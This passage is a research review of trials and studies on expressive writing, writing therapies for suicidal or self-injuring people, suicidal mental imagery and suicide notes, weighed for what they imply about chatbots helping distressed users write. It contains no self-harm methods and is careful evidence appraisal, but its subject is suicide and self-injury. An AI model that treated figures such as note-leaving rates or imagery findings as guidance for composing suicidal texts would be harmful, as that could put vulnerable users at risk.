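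Gortner and colleagues concluded that less brooding led to less depression, but their mediation analysis has the same weakness as the one in Houston. It covered only 48 students, and the key measurements of brooding and depression came from the same six-month session, so an improvement in mood might equally have reduced the brooding.

Writing may also help people who have unwanted thoughts about a coming event. In *Expressive writing moderates the relation between intrusive thoughts and depressive symptoms* (1997), Lepore asked people facing graduate entrance exams to write about the exam or a trivial subject. Between one month and three days before the exam, depressive symptoms fell among those who wrote about it and stayed relatively high among the others.

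Current depression isn't a clear warning sign either. Krpan and colleagues (2013) recruited people with a current diagnosis, and depression scores in the expressive writing group fell straight after the exercise and were still lower four weeks later. *Self-Distancing May Be Harmful* (Giovanetti, Revord and colleagues, 2019) cites this trial as evidence that writing can help people with depression. The participants had volunteered for a writing study, though, so they may have been unusually open to it. Maslej and colleagues found no improvement in their pilot. Together, the results are consistent with writing sometimes helping depressed people and sometimes doing nothing, but neither trial shows it making them worse.

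### People who usually keep their feelings to themselves

Writing may also harm people who don't normally express emotion. In *Randomized controlled trial of expressive writing for psychological and physical health*, Niles, Haltom and colleagues (2013) had 116 healthy young adults write for 20 minutes on four occasions. Some explored their most stressful experience of the past five years, and others described how they spent their time. After three months, the groups didn't differ on average in anxiety, depression or physical symptoms.

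The average change in anxiety concealed opposite changes among people assigned to expressive writing. Niles and colleagues estimated that anxiety rose by 0.69 standard deviations in those whose emotional expressiveness was one standard deviation below the mean and fell by 0.45 in those one standard deviation above it. Expressiveness made no difference to anxiety in the control group. The result also met the stricter significance threshold they had set because they were running nine such tests.

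They concluded that expressive writing may be unsuitable for people who don't usually express emotions. This fits the matching hypothesis, that people do best with a way of coping that resembles how they usually cope. *Writing about emotions versus goals* (2008) reached a similar conclusion. Among people who tended to explore their feelings, hostility had fallen more one month after writing about emotions than after writing about their best possible self. The reverse was true for people who didn't tend to explore their feelings.

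But Gortner and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. Six months after the writing, students who hid their emotions averaged 4.5 points on a depression questionnaire if they had done expressive writing and 6.3 if they had done control writing. More open students averaged 7.0 after expressive writing and 4.2 after control writing, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. All four averages are below the usual threshold for mild depression.

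Gortner and colleagues thought that quiet people needed an outlet more, and some of their participants agreed. One wrote that being made to write out their feelings "literally changed me". A more talkative student said the exercise had added little because she already told her friends everything.

Differences in participants and measures may explain why the two studies disagree. Niles and colleagues excluded anyone with a psychiatric disorder and found the split only in anxiety, while Gortner and colleagues recruited students with past depressive symptoms and measured depression. Hiding emotions may also differ from lacking the habit of expressing them. But earlier research is similarly divided. Niles and colleagues describe some studies in which expressive people gained more from writing, and others in which the people who gained more were ambivalent about expressing emotion or had trouble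 describing it. Rude, who also worked on the 2006 study, later obtained a result closer to Niles's. *Expressivity and Neuroticism As Moderators of Expressive Writing Effects* (Rude, Lantrip and Aguirre, 2020) reports that among highly neurotic students, the inexpressive ones did worse with expressive writing than with control writing.

Two details of the trial by Niles and colleagues matter for applying it to people in crisis. First, the researchers removed the question about suicidal thoughts from one of their depression questionnaires to satisfy an ethics board, so that questionnaire couldn't detect whether writing changed such thoughts. Second, the expressive writers rated the writing's negative effects at 1.9 out of 7 on average, the same as the control group, and its value at 5.1, compared with the control group's 2.9. If some of them did become more anxious, these averages didn't reveal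 it. A chatbot company that relied on satisfaction scores could miss the same problem.

### Writing about oneself in the third person

How people write might also matter. People who describe a painful event from a distance, as if watching someone else, often feel less upset in the moment. Giovanetti and colleagues therefore expected distance to protect students who tend to interpret bad events in ways that make depression more likely. They asked students to write for five to ten minutes a day for two weeks about whatever was stressing them most. Some wrote normally, while others referred to themselves by name and as "he" or "she".

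The prediction failed in both studies. In the first, with 104 students, third-person writers averaged 8.0 points on a depression questionnaire at the end and first-person writers averaged 4.8, after adjusting for their starting scores. The second study added a group who only listed each day's most stressful event. Third-person writers averaged 9.2, first-person writers 4.8 and the listing group 6.6. Unlike Sbarra's trial, the second study had a comparison group that did almost no writing, so it's better evidence that a writing exercise made people worse.

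Giovanetti and colleagues suggest several reasons. Writing "Jordan was sad" may make it harder to name one's own feelings or to say anything kind about oneself. It may also encourage writers to judge themselves as they would a stranger, blaming their character instead of their circumstances. The researchers wanted students to write freely, so they didn't collect the diaries and couldn't check any of these ideas against what the students wrote.

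They also suggest that distance soothes people for a while without improving their mood over weeks. If so, comfort during writing would predict the outcome no better than distress does. Their suggestion, if right, would also complicate the common advice to turn painful experience into fiction. But these students wrote about their own day with the pronouns changed, and writing about an invented character may work differently.

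First-person writing didn't raise depressive symptoms, including in the students whose thinking habits put them most at risk. This was true even though the instructions seem to invite brooding, since they told students to think about what had caused the event and what it meant about them and their future.

### Small samples and many possible moderators

| Trial | Participants | Trait | Result of expressive writing for people with the trait |
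|---|---|---|---|
| Sbarra and colleagues | 90 separated adults | Searching for meaning | More distress than after control writing |
| Sloan and colleagues, 2008 | 69 new students | Brooding | Fewer depressive symptoms than low brooders who wrote |
| Gortner and colleagues | 90 students with past depressive symptoms | Hiding emotions | Fewer depressive symptoms than after control writing |
| Niles and colleagues | 116 healthy adults | Low expressiveness | More anxiety than before |
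| Giovanetti and colleagues, second study | 77 students | Depressive thinking habits | No increase in first person, most symptoms in third person |
| Paquin and colleagues | 1,058 women after a flood | 13 traits, not including rumination | No effect on post-traumatic stress |

In these trials, rumination doesn't reliably predict whom writing will harm. Sbarra's trial, on a generous reading, supports having a chatbot steer brooders away from expressive writing, while the 2008 trial by Sloan and colleagues is evidence against it. The results may differ because Sbarra's participants wrote about a recent loss and Sloan's were students starting college. But someone could have invented an equally good explanation for the opposite results.

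The samples are too small to show whether writing affects some kinds of people differently from others. Suppose Sbarra's 90 participants were divided equally among three groups, with 60 people doing some form of expressive writing and 30 doing control writing. The standard error of the difference between expressive and control writing is √(1/60 + 1/30), or about 0.22 standard deviations. If we split everyone into equal halves by some trait, the standard error within each half grows to about 0.32. Comparing the halves combines the uncertainty of both estimates and raises it to 0.45. The effect of writing would then have to differ by almost 0.9 standard deviations between the halves to reach statistical significance. Adjusting for people's initial scores reduces this somewhat, but the required difference is still far larger than the average effect of writing, which is around 0.15 or less. If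 a trial this small does find a significant difference, the estimate is probably exaggerated, and chance may even have reversed its direction.

Researchers can also test many traits, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If none of 13 traits mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 49% chance (1 − 0.95¹³) that at least one would appear significant at the usual 5% level. In Houston, Paquin and colleagues tested 13 traits against six outcomes, so about four of the 78 tests would be expected to appear significant by chance. They found two significant results, one for depression and one for a closely related measure. Both involved how a woman judged the hurricane's consequences for her family, and both seemed to come from neutral rather than expressive writing. Among women who judged the consequences neutral or positive, those who wrote about topics such as work and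 health were more depressed than those who wrote nothing.

Not every test is published, either. Niles and colleagues describe a review by Lumley that discusses findings omitted from the published reports of two trials. In those findings, people who had difficulty understanding or expressing emotions tended to get worse after expressive writing. The findings might also have been left out if they had been favorable, and nobody knows how many others have gone unpublished.

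The Harvey trial was large enough to detect a much smaller difference, but its questionnaires didn't measure rumination. By the same rough calculation, the 527 women in its two writing groups who completed the follow-up were enough to detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between those who ruminated a great deal and those who ruminated little.

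## Trials of writing with people who were suicidal or self-injuring

*Internet-based treatment for PTSD reduces distress*, which tested online writing assignments for trauma, excluded applicants with severe depression or suicidal intentions, as many studies of therapeutic writing do. A few trials, however, have deliberately recruited people who were suicidal or injuring themselves. None of those below asked participants to write a poem, a story or a farewell letter, so they offer only indirect evidence about such requests.

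### Students with suicidal thoughts

Kovac and Range (2002), in *Does Writing About Suicidal Thoughts and Feelings Reduce Them?*, enrolled 121 undergraduates screened for suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The students wrote for 20 minutes on four days over two weeks. Kovac and Range randomly assigned some to reinterpret traumatic events and emotions, and others to write about such events and then rewrite them, much as patients in exposure therapy repeatedly return to a memory. A third group wrote about innocuous topics. If suicidal thoughts ease when people make sense of an event or get used to remembering it, at least one of the trauma groups should have done better than the group writing about innocuous topics.

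Ninety-eight students completed every assessment, and six weeks after the writing the three groups did not differ in suicidality or depression. All three reported fewer automatic negative thoughts over the two weeks and higher self-regard at follow-up. All three also made more visits to the health centre, the outcome that had looked most promising in 1986.

These shared changes are hard to interpret because every student wrote something. People selected for a study because they feel bad tend to feel better later whatever they do, an effect called regression to the mean. The extra health-centre visits might reflect the time of year, or taking part in a study might have made students more willing to seek help. Writing about trauma probably didn't cause the extra visits, since the students who wrote about innocuous topics also made more of them.

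The trial doesn't show that writing is safe for suicidal students, either. With about 33 students in each group, it could easily have missed a benefit or harm two or three times as large as the average effect of expressive writing. Another 23 students, 19% of those who enrolled, did not complete all the assessments. If the writing upset some of them, the comparison would not show it.

### Daily writing by people who self-injure

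An online experiment resembles chatbot use more closely, although nobody replied to what participants wrote. Hooley, Fox and colleagues (2018), in *Novel online daily diary interventions for nonsuicidal self-injury*, recruited 144 adults from internet forums about self-injury and serious mental health problems. All had injured themselves at least twice in the past month without intending to die. They wrote at home, on a computer or phone, for five minutes a day over 28 days.

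Hooley and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three tasks:

- The 49 people in the positive group described something they had done that day that made them feel good about themselves. Hooley and colleagues had designed this task to reduce self-criticism, which they regard as one of the causes of self-injury.
- The 49 people in the expressive group explored their thoughts and emotions about something that had bothered them that day.
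- The 46 people in the journal group described how they had spent the day, leaving out all emotions and opinions.

The expressive task was a much shorter version of the usual exercise, and it concerned the day's worries instead of a major stressful event.

Across the whole sample, self-injury, self-criticism, depression and suicidal ideation all fell during the month. The three groups did not differ in self-injury, depression, suicide plans or suicidal behaviour, either then or later. The positive group was less self-critical than the journal group at the end of the month, but this advantage didn't last.

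The expressive group did report more days of suicidal ideation than the journal group at the end of the month (p = .04) and three months later (p = .001), though the difference was not significant at the one-month follow-up. Converted into ratios, the published coefficients give about 1.9 times as many days at the end of the month and 1.8 times as many at three months. These ratios are rough because the statistical model treats people who had no such days separately. At three months, the expressive group also reported more days of ideation than the positive group (p = .048).

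Hooley and colleagues nonetheless call it reassuring that expressive writing did not make negative outcomes more likely. This fits their results for self-injury but is hard to reconcile with their figures for suicidal thoughts.

The expressive task may have kept people's attention on what was wrong, or the factual journal may have helped. Hooley and colleagues cite a trial by Celano and colleagues that compared positive psychology exercises with a control task in high-risk patients leaving hospital. Patients given the control task, which was to recount three events from each day in a neutral way, had larger reductions in depression and suicidality. In Sbarra's study, separated adults who were searching for meaning also did best when they just recorded their days. The self-injury trial had no group that wrote nothing, so we cannot tell from it whether expressive writing did harm or factual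 writing did good.

Chance is a third possibility. Hooley and colleagues compared the expressive and journal groups on seven outcomes at three points in time, and we would expect about one of those 21 comparisons to look significant by chance. They found two, both for the same outcome. Suicidal ideation was not a primary outcome, and they registered the trial only after collecting the data. The finding needs replication, but it is the clearest sign of possible harm from any trial of writing with people at risk. Anyone offering such people a daily journal of worries should take it seriously.

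The expressive writers gave no sign of a problem. They completed an average of 23.7 of the 28 entries, compared with 21.3 in the positive group, and enjoyed the writing more.

Participants also knew that the research team read their entries every day, and Hooley and colleagues think the sense of connection this gave them may have helped all three groups. If so, people who keep a diary that nobody reads might improve less.

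### Writing therapy on a psychiatric ward

*Written Exposure Therapy for Suicide in a Psychiatric Inpatient Unit* (Tyler, Fina and colleagues, 2022) describes four US service members with PTSD who received written exposure therapy, the five-session treatment for PTSD, while in hospital for acute suicide risk. Trauma symptoms and suicidal ideation both declined in three of them. People admitted in a crisis often improve in hospital anyway, so without a comparison group these results show only that the treatment is feasible.

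A randomised trial followed at an army hospital at Fort Hood, Texas. According to the registration reproduced by Syfrah (2020), a website that lists clinical trials, patients wrote about the same trauma for 30 minutes in each of five sessions. They did not write about wanting to die. Before the first writing session, each patient made a crisis response plan, a short list of steps to take in a suicidal crisis, and the therapist reviewed how to use it at the start of every later session. MSRC's *Decreasing Suicide Risk Among Service Members With Posttraumatic Stress*, a page from the consortium that backed the research, explains that the plan was meant to manage the patients' risk.

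*Written exposure therapy for posttraumatic stress symptoms and suicide risk* (Kearns, Straud and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 patients who received the writing and the plan on top of usual care with 48 who received usual care alone. The groups did not differ in suicidal ideation, whether clinicians assessed it or patients reported it. Clinicians also found no difference in trauma symptoms, but the patients who wrote reported a larger improvement, especially in the month after leaving hospital. Those patients knew they had received an extra treatment, which may have affected their answers.

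Usual care on the ward already included daily contact with staff, medication and help with planning for discharge, so any benefit from writing had to come on top of these. The trial found no sign that writing about trauma worsens suicidal thoughts under these conditions. But it enrolled 95 patients instead of the planned 124, and a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit or harm.

A newer version of the treatment has patients write about the suicidal crisis itself. *Written Exposure Therapy for Suicide Prevention (WET-SP)* (2025) sets out the design of a trial with service members, veterans and military family members in hospital because of suicidal thoughts, a suicide plan or an attempt. The registration, NCT05878795, describes the treatment in more detail, as Syfrah reproduces it:

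1. The patient has five sessions, one a day while in hospital. The first lasts about an hour and the others about 40 minutes. Anyone who goes home early has the remaining sessions as an outpatient.
2. The therapist gives instructions for the writing and stresses the importance of describing the crisis in detail and exploring the deepest emotions around it.
3. The patient writes for 30 minutes, about the same crisis every time.
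4. Patient and therapist then talk about what the writing was like.
5. From the second session on, the therapist also gives feedback on what the patient wrote last time.

The investigators expect this to work partly by making patients feel less cut off from other people. They will also check whether the shape of a patient's story predicts how much the patient benefits.

This trial is more relevant than its predecessor to the question of rehearsal, because patients repeatedly return to a detailed memory of nearly dying. Habituation could make that memory less painful, or it could weaken a fear that protects them. But the patients are describing a crisis they survived, and a therapist reads every page, so good results would support supervised writing about a past crisis. They would be much weaker evidence about someone describing a future crisis alone at night.

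The investigators plan to enrol 160 people and compare the treatment plus usual care with usual care alone. The main outcome is suicidal thoughts, measured with a four-item questionnaire at 10, 20 and 30 weeks. Recruitment began in August 2024, and the registration gave June 2026 as the expected end date. That month, Find Trial's *Written Exposure Therapy to prevent suicide in military members* still listed the enrolment figure as an estimate, and no results appear to have been published since.

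### A planned trial with young people

Researchers in Korea plan to test structured expressive writing with 160 people aged 13 to 24 who have a history of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-injury. All must be receiving mental health care or have been assessed as at risk in the past six months. People who need to go into hospital immediately can't take part.

The trial registration NCT07479823, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), describes guided writing for 15 to 20 minutes several times a week over four weeks, on topics including emotions, relationships and the meaning of difficult experiences. The main outcome is suicidal ideation after four and eight weeks, and the researchers will also measure depression, impulsivity, self-esteem and difficulty identifying feelings. In March 2026 they had not started recruiting, and expect to finish in March 2028.

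The young people who write will also receive usual care, and the comparison group will receive only usual care. This design can show whether adding the programme helps, but not whether any benefit comes from writing about emotions. A third group keeping a factual journal, as in the self-injury trial, would show whether that plainer task helps young people more.

### Telling the story of a suicide attempt

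Some treatments for suicidal people begin with an account of a past crisis and use it to plan for the next one. One, the Attempted Suicide Short Intervention Program (ASSIP), has three sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, usually a week apart. *A Novel Brief Therapy for Patients Who Attempt Suicide* (Gysin-Maillart, Schwab and colleagues, 2016) describes each session.

In the first session, the patient tells the therapist how they came to attempt suicide, and the therapist films the conversation. In the second, they sit side by side, watch parts of the recording and work out how emotional pain turned into action. The patient takes home a handout arguing that suicide is not a rational act and is asked to return it with written comments. The therapist then drafts a summary of what led to the attempt. In the third session, they revise the draft together and agree on long-term goals, warning signs and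 safety strategies. The patient carries these on a folded leaflet, along with a card of telephone numbers, and receives letters from the therapist for two years.

The patient therefore does little of the writing. They tell their story aloud, and the therapist drafts the summary after two long conversations. The patient then corrects the draft, which is meant to help them recognise the next crisis early enough to stay alive. These differences make it an imperfect precedent for a chatbot that drafts text for someone in distress.

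Gysin-Maillart and colleagues tested ASSIP in Bern with 120 people who had recently attempted suicide. Half received ASSIP and usual care, and the other half received a single assessment interview and usual care. Over two years, the ASSIP group made 5 further attempts and the control group made 41. Some people in the control group made several attempts, so it's better to compare the number of people who attempted suicide again, which was 5 of 60 with ASSIP and 16 of 60 without it. One person in each group died by suicide.

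That is a large difference for three sessions. By chance, more people in the control group had a history of repeated attempts (21, compared with 10), but the estimated risk was still 78% lower with the programme after adjusting for this. The programme did not reduce suicidal thoughts more than the control condition did. Gysin-Maillart and colleagues consider this consistent with ASSIP's main aim, which is to give patients safety strategies against suicidal behaviour, not to reduce suicidal thoughts. Patients who felt they had a better relationship with the therapist after the first session had fewer suicidal thoughts one and two years later. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that the written materials alone would have the same effect.

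An independent trial in Helsinki did not reproduce the benefit. *A Randomized Clinical Trial of Attempted Suicide Short Intervention Program* (Arvilommi, Valkonen and colleagues, 2022) compared ASSIP with crisis counselling, typically three conversations. Over two years, 26 of 89 people in the ASSIP group and 25 of 71 in the counselling group attempted suicide again. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with effects ranging from a 62% reduction in the odds of another attempt to a 50% increase.

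The comparison treatment in Helsinki was stronger, since some counsellors also discussed warning signs and safety strategies. None of them used the video, the handout or the letters, so these features may add little to a few sessions with someone who listens. But ASSIP patients in Helsinki attempted suicide about as often as control patients had in Bern, which suggests that the patients in the two cities differed too, or that the Bern result was partly due to chance. A larger trial in Sweden may settle the question. Decentrialz, another website that lists trials, listed it as recruiting in August 2025, with a target of 460 participants. *A study protocol of the effectiveness of the Attempted Suicide Short Intervention* explains that the programme is again being added to regular treatment.

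### A plan on an index card

In crisis response planning, by contrast, the patient does the writing, but only a few lines. The patient and therapist identify the signs that a crisis is beginning, what the patient can do alone to feel less distressed, and which friends or relatives to contact. The patient writes these on an index card, along with professional sources of help.

*Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk* (Bryan, Mintz and colleagues, 2017) tested the plan with 97 US soldiers who had come for an emergency mental health appointment. All had recent suicidal thoughts or had attempted suicide at some point. One group made the standard plan. A second group made the plan and also talked about their reasons for living, which they wrote on the back of the card. The third made a "contract for safety", in which the therapist asked whether the soldier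 could stay safe at home. All three groups received a risk assessment, supportive listening, crisis numbers and a referral for treatment.

Over six months, 3 of the 65 soldiers with a plan and 5 of the 32 with a contract attempted suicide. Bryan and colleagues estimate that the plan reduced the risk by 76% (confidence interval 4% to 94%). Suicidal ideation also declined faster among soldiers with a plan. Adding reasons for living made no detectable difference.

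Eight people are too few to support a precise estimate. A simple test of the raw counts gives a p-value of about .11, but it ignores when the attempts happened and who dropped out. The published analysis, which takes timing into account, gives .028. The army closed the study for a year, and it reached only about a quarter of its planned 360 participants. Some experts suspect that safety contracts do harm, which would make the plan look better than it is.

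| Trial | Treatment | Comparison | People who attempted suicide: treatment | People who attempted suicide: comparison | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gysin-Maillart and colleagues | ASSIP | One assessment interview | 5 of 60 | 16 of 60 | 2 years |
| Arvilommi and colleagues | ASSIP | Crisis counselling | 26 of 89 | 25 of 71 | 2 years |
| Bryan and colleagues | Crisis response plan | Contract for safety | 3 of 65 | 5 of 32 | 6 months |

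Clinicians sometimes also start the planning session by asking people who have been suicidal to "tell the story" of their most recent episode, as *Content Analysis of Warning Signs Identified as Part of Crisis Response Planning* describes. In *Collaboration matters*, Lohani, Bryan and colleagues (2024) tested this step by randomly assigning people to tell their story or answer a structured interview before the same intervention. Janssen, Mérelle and colleagues (2025) report in *Cognitive Behavior Therapy With and Without Narrative Assessment and Suicide Attempts* that those who told their story had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards.

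Janssen and colleagues then looked at suicide attempts across 23 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy with 3,262 participants. In the 14 trials where therapy included the story of a crisis, patients who received it were 32% less likely to attempt suicide than controls. In the other nine trials, therapy made no detectable difference. But participants in those nine were younger, with an average age of 18 rather than 27, and made far fewer attempts, so a benefit would have been harder to find. None of the 23 trials was designed to test the effect of the story itself.

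If telling the story does help, it may be because of how clinicians use it. Janssen and colleagues describe a therapist who keeps the patient focused on the events of one crisis, including whatever delayed or eased it, and then chooses what to treat. A chatbot could ask similar questions, but it would copy only the first step if it stopped once the story was vivid and complete, without going on to what the person could do next time.

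### Asking about suicide and composing a text about it

Research gives little support to the worry that asking someone about suicide will put the idea into their head. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies of adults and adolescents, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal ideation among those asked. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann, 2018) pooled such studies and also found no significant harm from the questions.

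These reviews support having a chatbot ask a distressed user directly about suicide. They offer little guidance on whether it should help write a suicidal text, because writing one is different from answering a question. Someone can answer truthfully in one word and move on, whereas a person writing a farewell letter may spend an hour choosing reasons, imagining how the family will react and revising sentences until the decision sounds settled. They may then reread the letter or leave it for someone to find.

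The two also differ in what usually follows. A clinician who asks about suicide and hears "yes" can ask about plans and arrange help, and researchers who ask often have a procedure for responding to people at risk. A model that supplies a well-written last paragraph has done what the user asked, and the conversation may end there unless the model also asks whether the user is in danger.

Writing about a wish to die could still be harmless, or even helpful, for many people. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who write about it with people who only answer questions about it, and measure suicidal thoughts in both groups over the following weeks. Effects on suicide attempts would be much harder to study. Arvilommi and colleagues calculated that they needed 240 patients to detect a halving of the attempt rate from 25%, and all their patients had entered the trial after a reported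 suicide attempt. Attempts are much rarer among chatbot users in general, so a trial with them would need far more people.

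## Studies of suicidal imagery, preparation and suicide notes

No trial has tested whether writing about one's own future suicide makes an attempt more likely. Such a trial would be unethical because researchers would have to assign suicidal people to write suicide notes and then count the attempts. The claim that writing can act as a rehearsal for self-harm is therefore based on theories about how people come to act on suicidal thoughts and observations of people who picture their suicide, prepare for it or leave a note.

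### How practice might make suicide easier

The psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed the best-known theory in which practice is a cause of suicide. He separates the desire to die from the ability to act on it. According to *The Life Span Model of Suicide and Its Neurobiological Foundation*, Joiner traces the desire to people's feelings that they don't belong and are a burden to others. The ability, called acquired capability, consists of a reduced fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain. People acquire it through repeated painful or frightening experiences, such as combat, violence or an earlier suicide attempt.

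Joiner's explanation relies partly on habituation. With repetition, a frightening experience becomes less frightening and can even start to bring relief. *Comfort from suicidal cognition in recurrently depressed patients* (Crane, Barnhofer and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the same might happen with suicidal thoughts. *Rescripting Suicidal Mental Imagery in Young People* (Schmaal, Paulik and colleagues, 2026) suggests that repeatedly picturing one's own suicide could reduce the fear of death.

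Someone writing a detailed account of their own death would presumably picture it in this way. But this extends the theory beyond Joiner's examples, which mostly involve physical danger or contact with real deaths, and neither team tested whether writing reduces fear.

The evidence on capability is mixed. *Suicide capability within the ideation-to-action framework* reviews seven studies in which a history of painful and provocative events distinguished people who had attempted suicide from people who had only thought about it, or from controls. The one study that compared fearlessness about death between people who had attempted suicide and people who had only thought about it found no difference. These findings fit poorly with the rehearsal hypothesis, because writing could plausibly reduce fear but doesn't cause pain or injury.

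It is also unclear whether capability for suicide precedes attempts or results from them. According to *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?*, most studies of adolescents link capability to past attempts, and few link it to later ones. In *The relevance of the interpersonal theory of suicide*, a study of autistic adults, those who had attempted suicide in the past year were less afraid of death than those who had only thought about suicide. But researchers can only study people who survived, and surviving an attempt may reduce the fear of death.

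Later theories also distinguish thinking about suicide from acting on it. In Rory O'Connor's integrated motivational–volitional model, feeling defeated and trapped leads to suicidal thoughts, and eight further factors affect whether a person acts on them. These factors include planning, fearlessness about death and mental images of dying.

For *Testing the Integrated Motivational-Volitional Model of suicidal behavior*, Christiansen, Konieczna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,581 Danish pupils aged 13 to 19, 30% of whom had seriously thought about suicide at some point. Such thoughts were more closely linked to self-harm among pupils who had more mental images of their own death. The abstract also lists fearlessness and pain tolerance as strengthening the link, but neither effect was significant in the detailed results. The pupils answered every question in a single survey, so some may have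 started having the images only after harming themselves.

### Flash-forwards

If mental practice matters, vivid images of a future suicide are an obvious thing to study. For *Imagery about suicide in depression*, Holmes, Crane and colleagues (2007) interviewed 15 people who had recovered from depression and had previously been suicidal. All of them remembered detailed images from their worst period, and for 13 the most significant image concerned the future. Holmes and colleagues called these images "flash-forwards" because they resembled the flashbacks of PTSD but showed something that had not happened. One person repeatedly pictured deciding whether to leave a final message, and had previously set out to act on the image.

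Participants who spent more time on suicidal images, or found them more real, had also had more severe suicidal thoughts. The correlations were .56 and .54, but with 15 people both are very imprecise. Half the group were also describing a period at least five and a half years in the past.

Holmes and colleagues worried about suicidal imagery because of experiments on everyday behaviour. People who imagine voting or revising for an exam become more likely to do it, and imagining an event makes it seem more probable. But most people have little reason to fear voting, so these experiments can't show whether imagining suicide overcomes the fear of death.

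*Mental imagery of suicide and non-suicidal self-injury* (Lawrence, Balkind and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 articles and found that about 74% of people in clinical samples had mental images of suicide. This limits how much a clinician can learn from the presence of such images alone. Even if every patient who went on to attempt suicide had them, learning that a patient has them would multiply the estimated risk by only about 1.35 (1/0.74). How vivid or compelling the images are might be more informative.

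Some evidence suggests that suicidal mental images indicate risk beyond that indicated by verbal suicidal thoughts. *The role of suicidal mental imagery and experiential avoidance in suicidality* (Maynard, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of undergraduates in which those with such images were more likely to have planned or attempted suicide, after adjustment for verbal thoughts. Schmaal and colleagues cite research in which images predicted later suicidal thoughts, urges to self-harm and acting on those urges. But Lawrence and colleagues call the evidence for a link with suicidal behaviour preliminary. A more recent conference abstract, *An Intensive Longitudinal Study of Suicidal Mental Imagery in Adolescence* (Goger, Shin and colleagues, 2025), reports that young people with such images had more severe suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but it does not report that the images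 predicted later attempts.

Flash-forwards are often involuntary, whereas writing is deliberate. Maynard and colleagues surveyed 197 students about both deliberate and intrusive images of suicide, and found that deliberate imagining explained more of the variation in suicidality. However, the questionnaires on deliberate imagining and suicidality partly measured the same thing, since one asked whether students had imagined what suicide would be like and the other asked whether they had thought about killing themselves. The finding therefore seems to add only limited support to the case against writing about one's suicide.

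In *Self‐harm‐related mental imagery*, Susi, Stewart and colleagues report that most of the young people in their study, all of whom had recently harmed themselves, thought such images made self-harm more likely. The participants' accounts should be taken seriously, but people can be wrong about the causes of their own behaviour, especially when they look back on a crisis.

### Comforting images and images that hold people back

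Suicidal images can be comforting as well as distressing. In the study by Holmes and colleagues, 12 of the 15 people had found their main image at least somewhat comforting. Crane and colleagues asked 217 people with recurrent depression and a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour how they reacted to such thoughts in general, and only about 15% reported much comfort.

Over the following year, 98 of the 217 participants relapsed into depression and answered questions about suicidal thoughts at that time. The more comforting they had found such thoughts at the start, the more severe the thoughts were at relapse, even after adjustment for their earlier suicidal thoughts. But comfort explained only an additional 4.5% of the variation, and it might be a sign of a more serious illness. Crane and colleagues found no link between comfort and later self-harm, though only ten people had harmed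 themselves.

Relief may also be part of how a crisis builds. Brüdern, Panitz and colleagues (2026), in *From emotion regulation to suicide-specific coping*, interviewed 12 people in hospital after an acute suicidal crisis. Eleven had used suicidal thoughts to manage painful emotions, and the thoughts brought short-term relief while the crisis got worse. Lawrence and colleagues similarly report that in experiments, imagining self-harm lowers emotional and physical arousal. Feeling calmer after writing a farewell letter is therefore poor evidence that the letter was safe to write.

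Other images seem to keep people alive. *The Meaning of Mental Imagery in Acute Suicidal Episodes*, based on repeated interviews with eight people, describes some images that drew them towards suicide and others that held them back. A study in the National Suicide Prevention Conference's *Poster Round Three* (2026) similarly found that some people pictured unwanted effects of their suicide on themselves and others. Someone who writes about how their death would affect their sister could therefore be moving towards suicide or away from it.

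Schmaal and colleagues were testing a therapy that changes only dangerous images, so they had to separate these cases. They classified an image as facilitating action if the young person said it increased the urge to act, made suicide seem more likely or possible, or contained details that could help them carry it out. They classified an image as protective if it was comforting or life-affirming, or if it discouraged suicide.

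The results from Crane and colleagues make it questionable to count comfort as protective. In *First-Hand Accounts of Suicidal Mental Imagery* (Carey, Keogh and Doyle, 2026), 15 adults described their images, and participants considered the comforting ones more dangerous. A chatbot that used the rule from Schmaal and colleagues might therefore treat some of the most worrying writing as harmless.

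The therapy uses rehearsal for the opposite purpose. The young person describes the image to a therapist, they develop a different ending together, and the young person practises imagining it vividly. Eleven people completed the pilot study, and none had more suicidal thoughts afterwards. The study had no control group and its follow-up was within a week, so it shows only that the approach merits a larger trial.

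### How clinicians and researchers classify a note

The Columbia scale, one of the most widely used interviews for assessing suicide risk, counts a suicide note as preparatory behaviour, as the official definitions do. *Older adults make sense of their suicidal behavior* quotes the scale's wording as "acts or preparation toward imminently making a suicide attempt". Because of the word "imminently", a letter that someone drafts with no attempt in view doesn't clearly meet the definition.

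In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, coders sorted people's preparations by purpose. They classed a suicide note as preparation for being dead rather than for the attempt itself, and they counted it as one act whether someone wrote two notes or ten. This is sensible for counting kinds of preparation, but it discards the information needed to test whether rehearsal increases risk. If it does, writing ten notes should increase risk more than writing two.

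Across eight follow-up studies using the Columbia scale, people with any recorded suicidal behaviour had about three times the odds of a later non-fatal attempt (odds ratio 3.1, 95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.3). But this category combines preparation with actual, interrupted and aborted attempts. A previous attempt on its own had a similar odds ratio (2.8), so the figures don't show how much preparation, or writing a suicide note in particular, adds to the risk.

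Many people who attempt suicide report no preparation. In *Demographic and clinical baseline characteristics from the Spanish SURVIVE prospective cohort study*, a study of people who had recently attempted suicide, 45% of the adolescents reported preparatory acts.

### How many people leave a note

Most people who die by suicide don't leave a note. *Who leaves a suicide note?* (Gotti, Turolla and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies comparing people who left one with people who didn't. In most of the largest studies, just under a third of people left a note.

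| People who died by suicide | Number of deaths | Share who left a note |
|---|---|---|
| 37 US states, 2013–2017 | 98,515 | 31% |
| Kobe, Japan, 1981–2001 | 5,161 | 30% |
| Kentucky, US | 2,936 | 18% |
| Queensland, Australia | 533 | 61% |
| Montreal, adolescents, 1978–1982 | 136 | 10% |

Some of the variation probably comes from differences in what investigators counted as a note, since definitions changed over the decades and some left out text messages and emails. The review excluded studies that compared different types of notes, or real notes with simulated ones.

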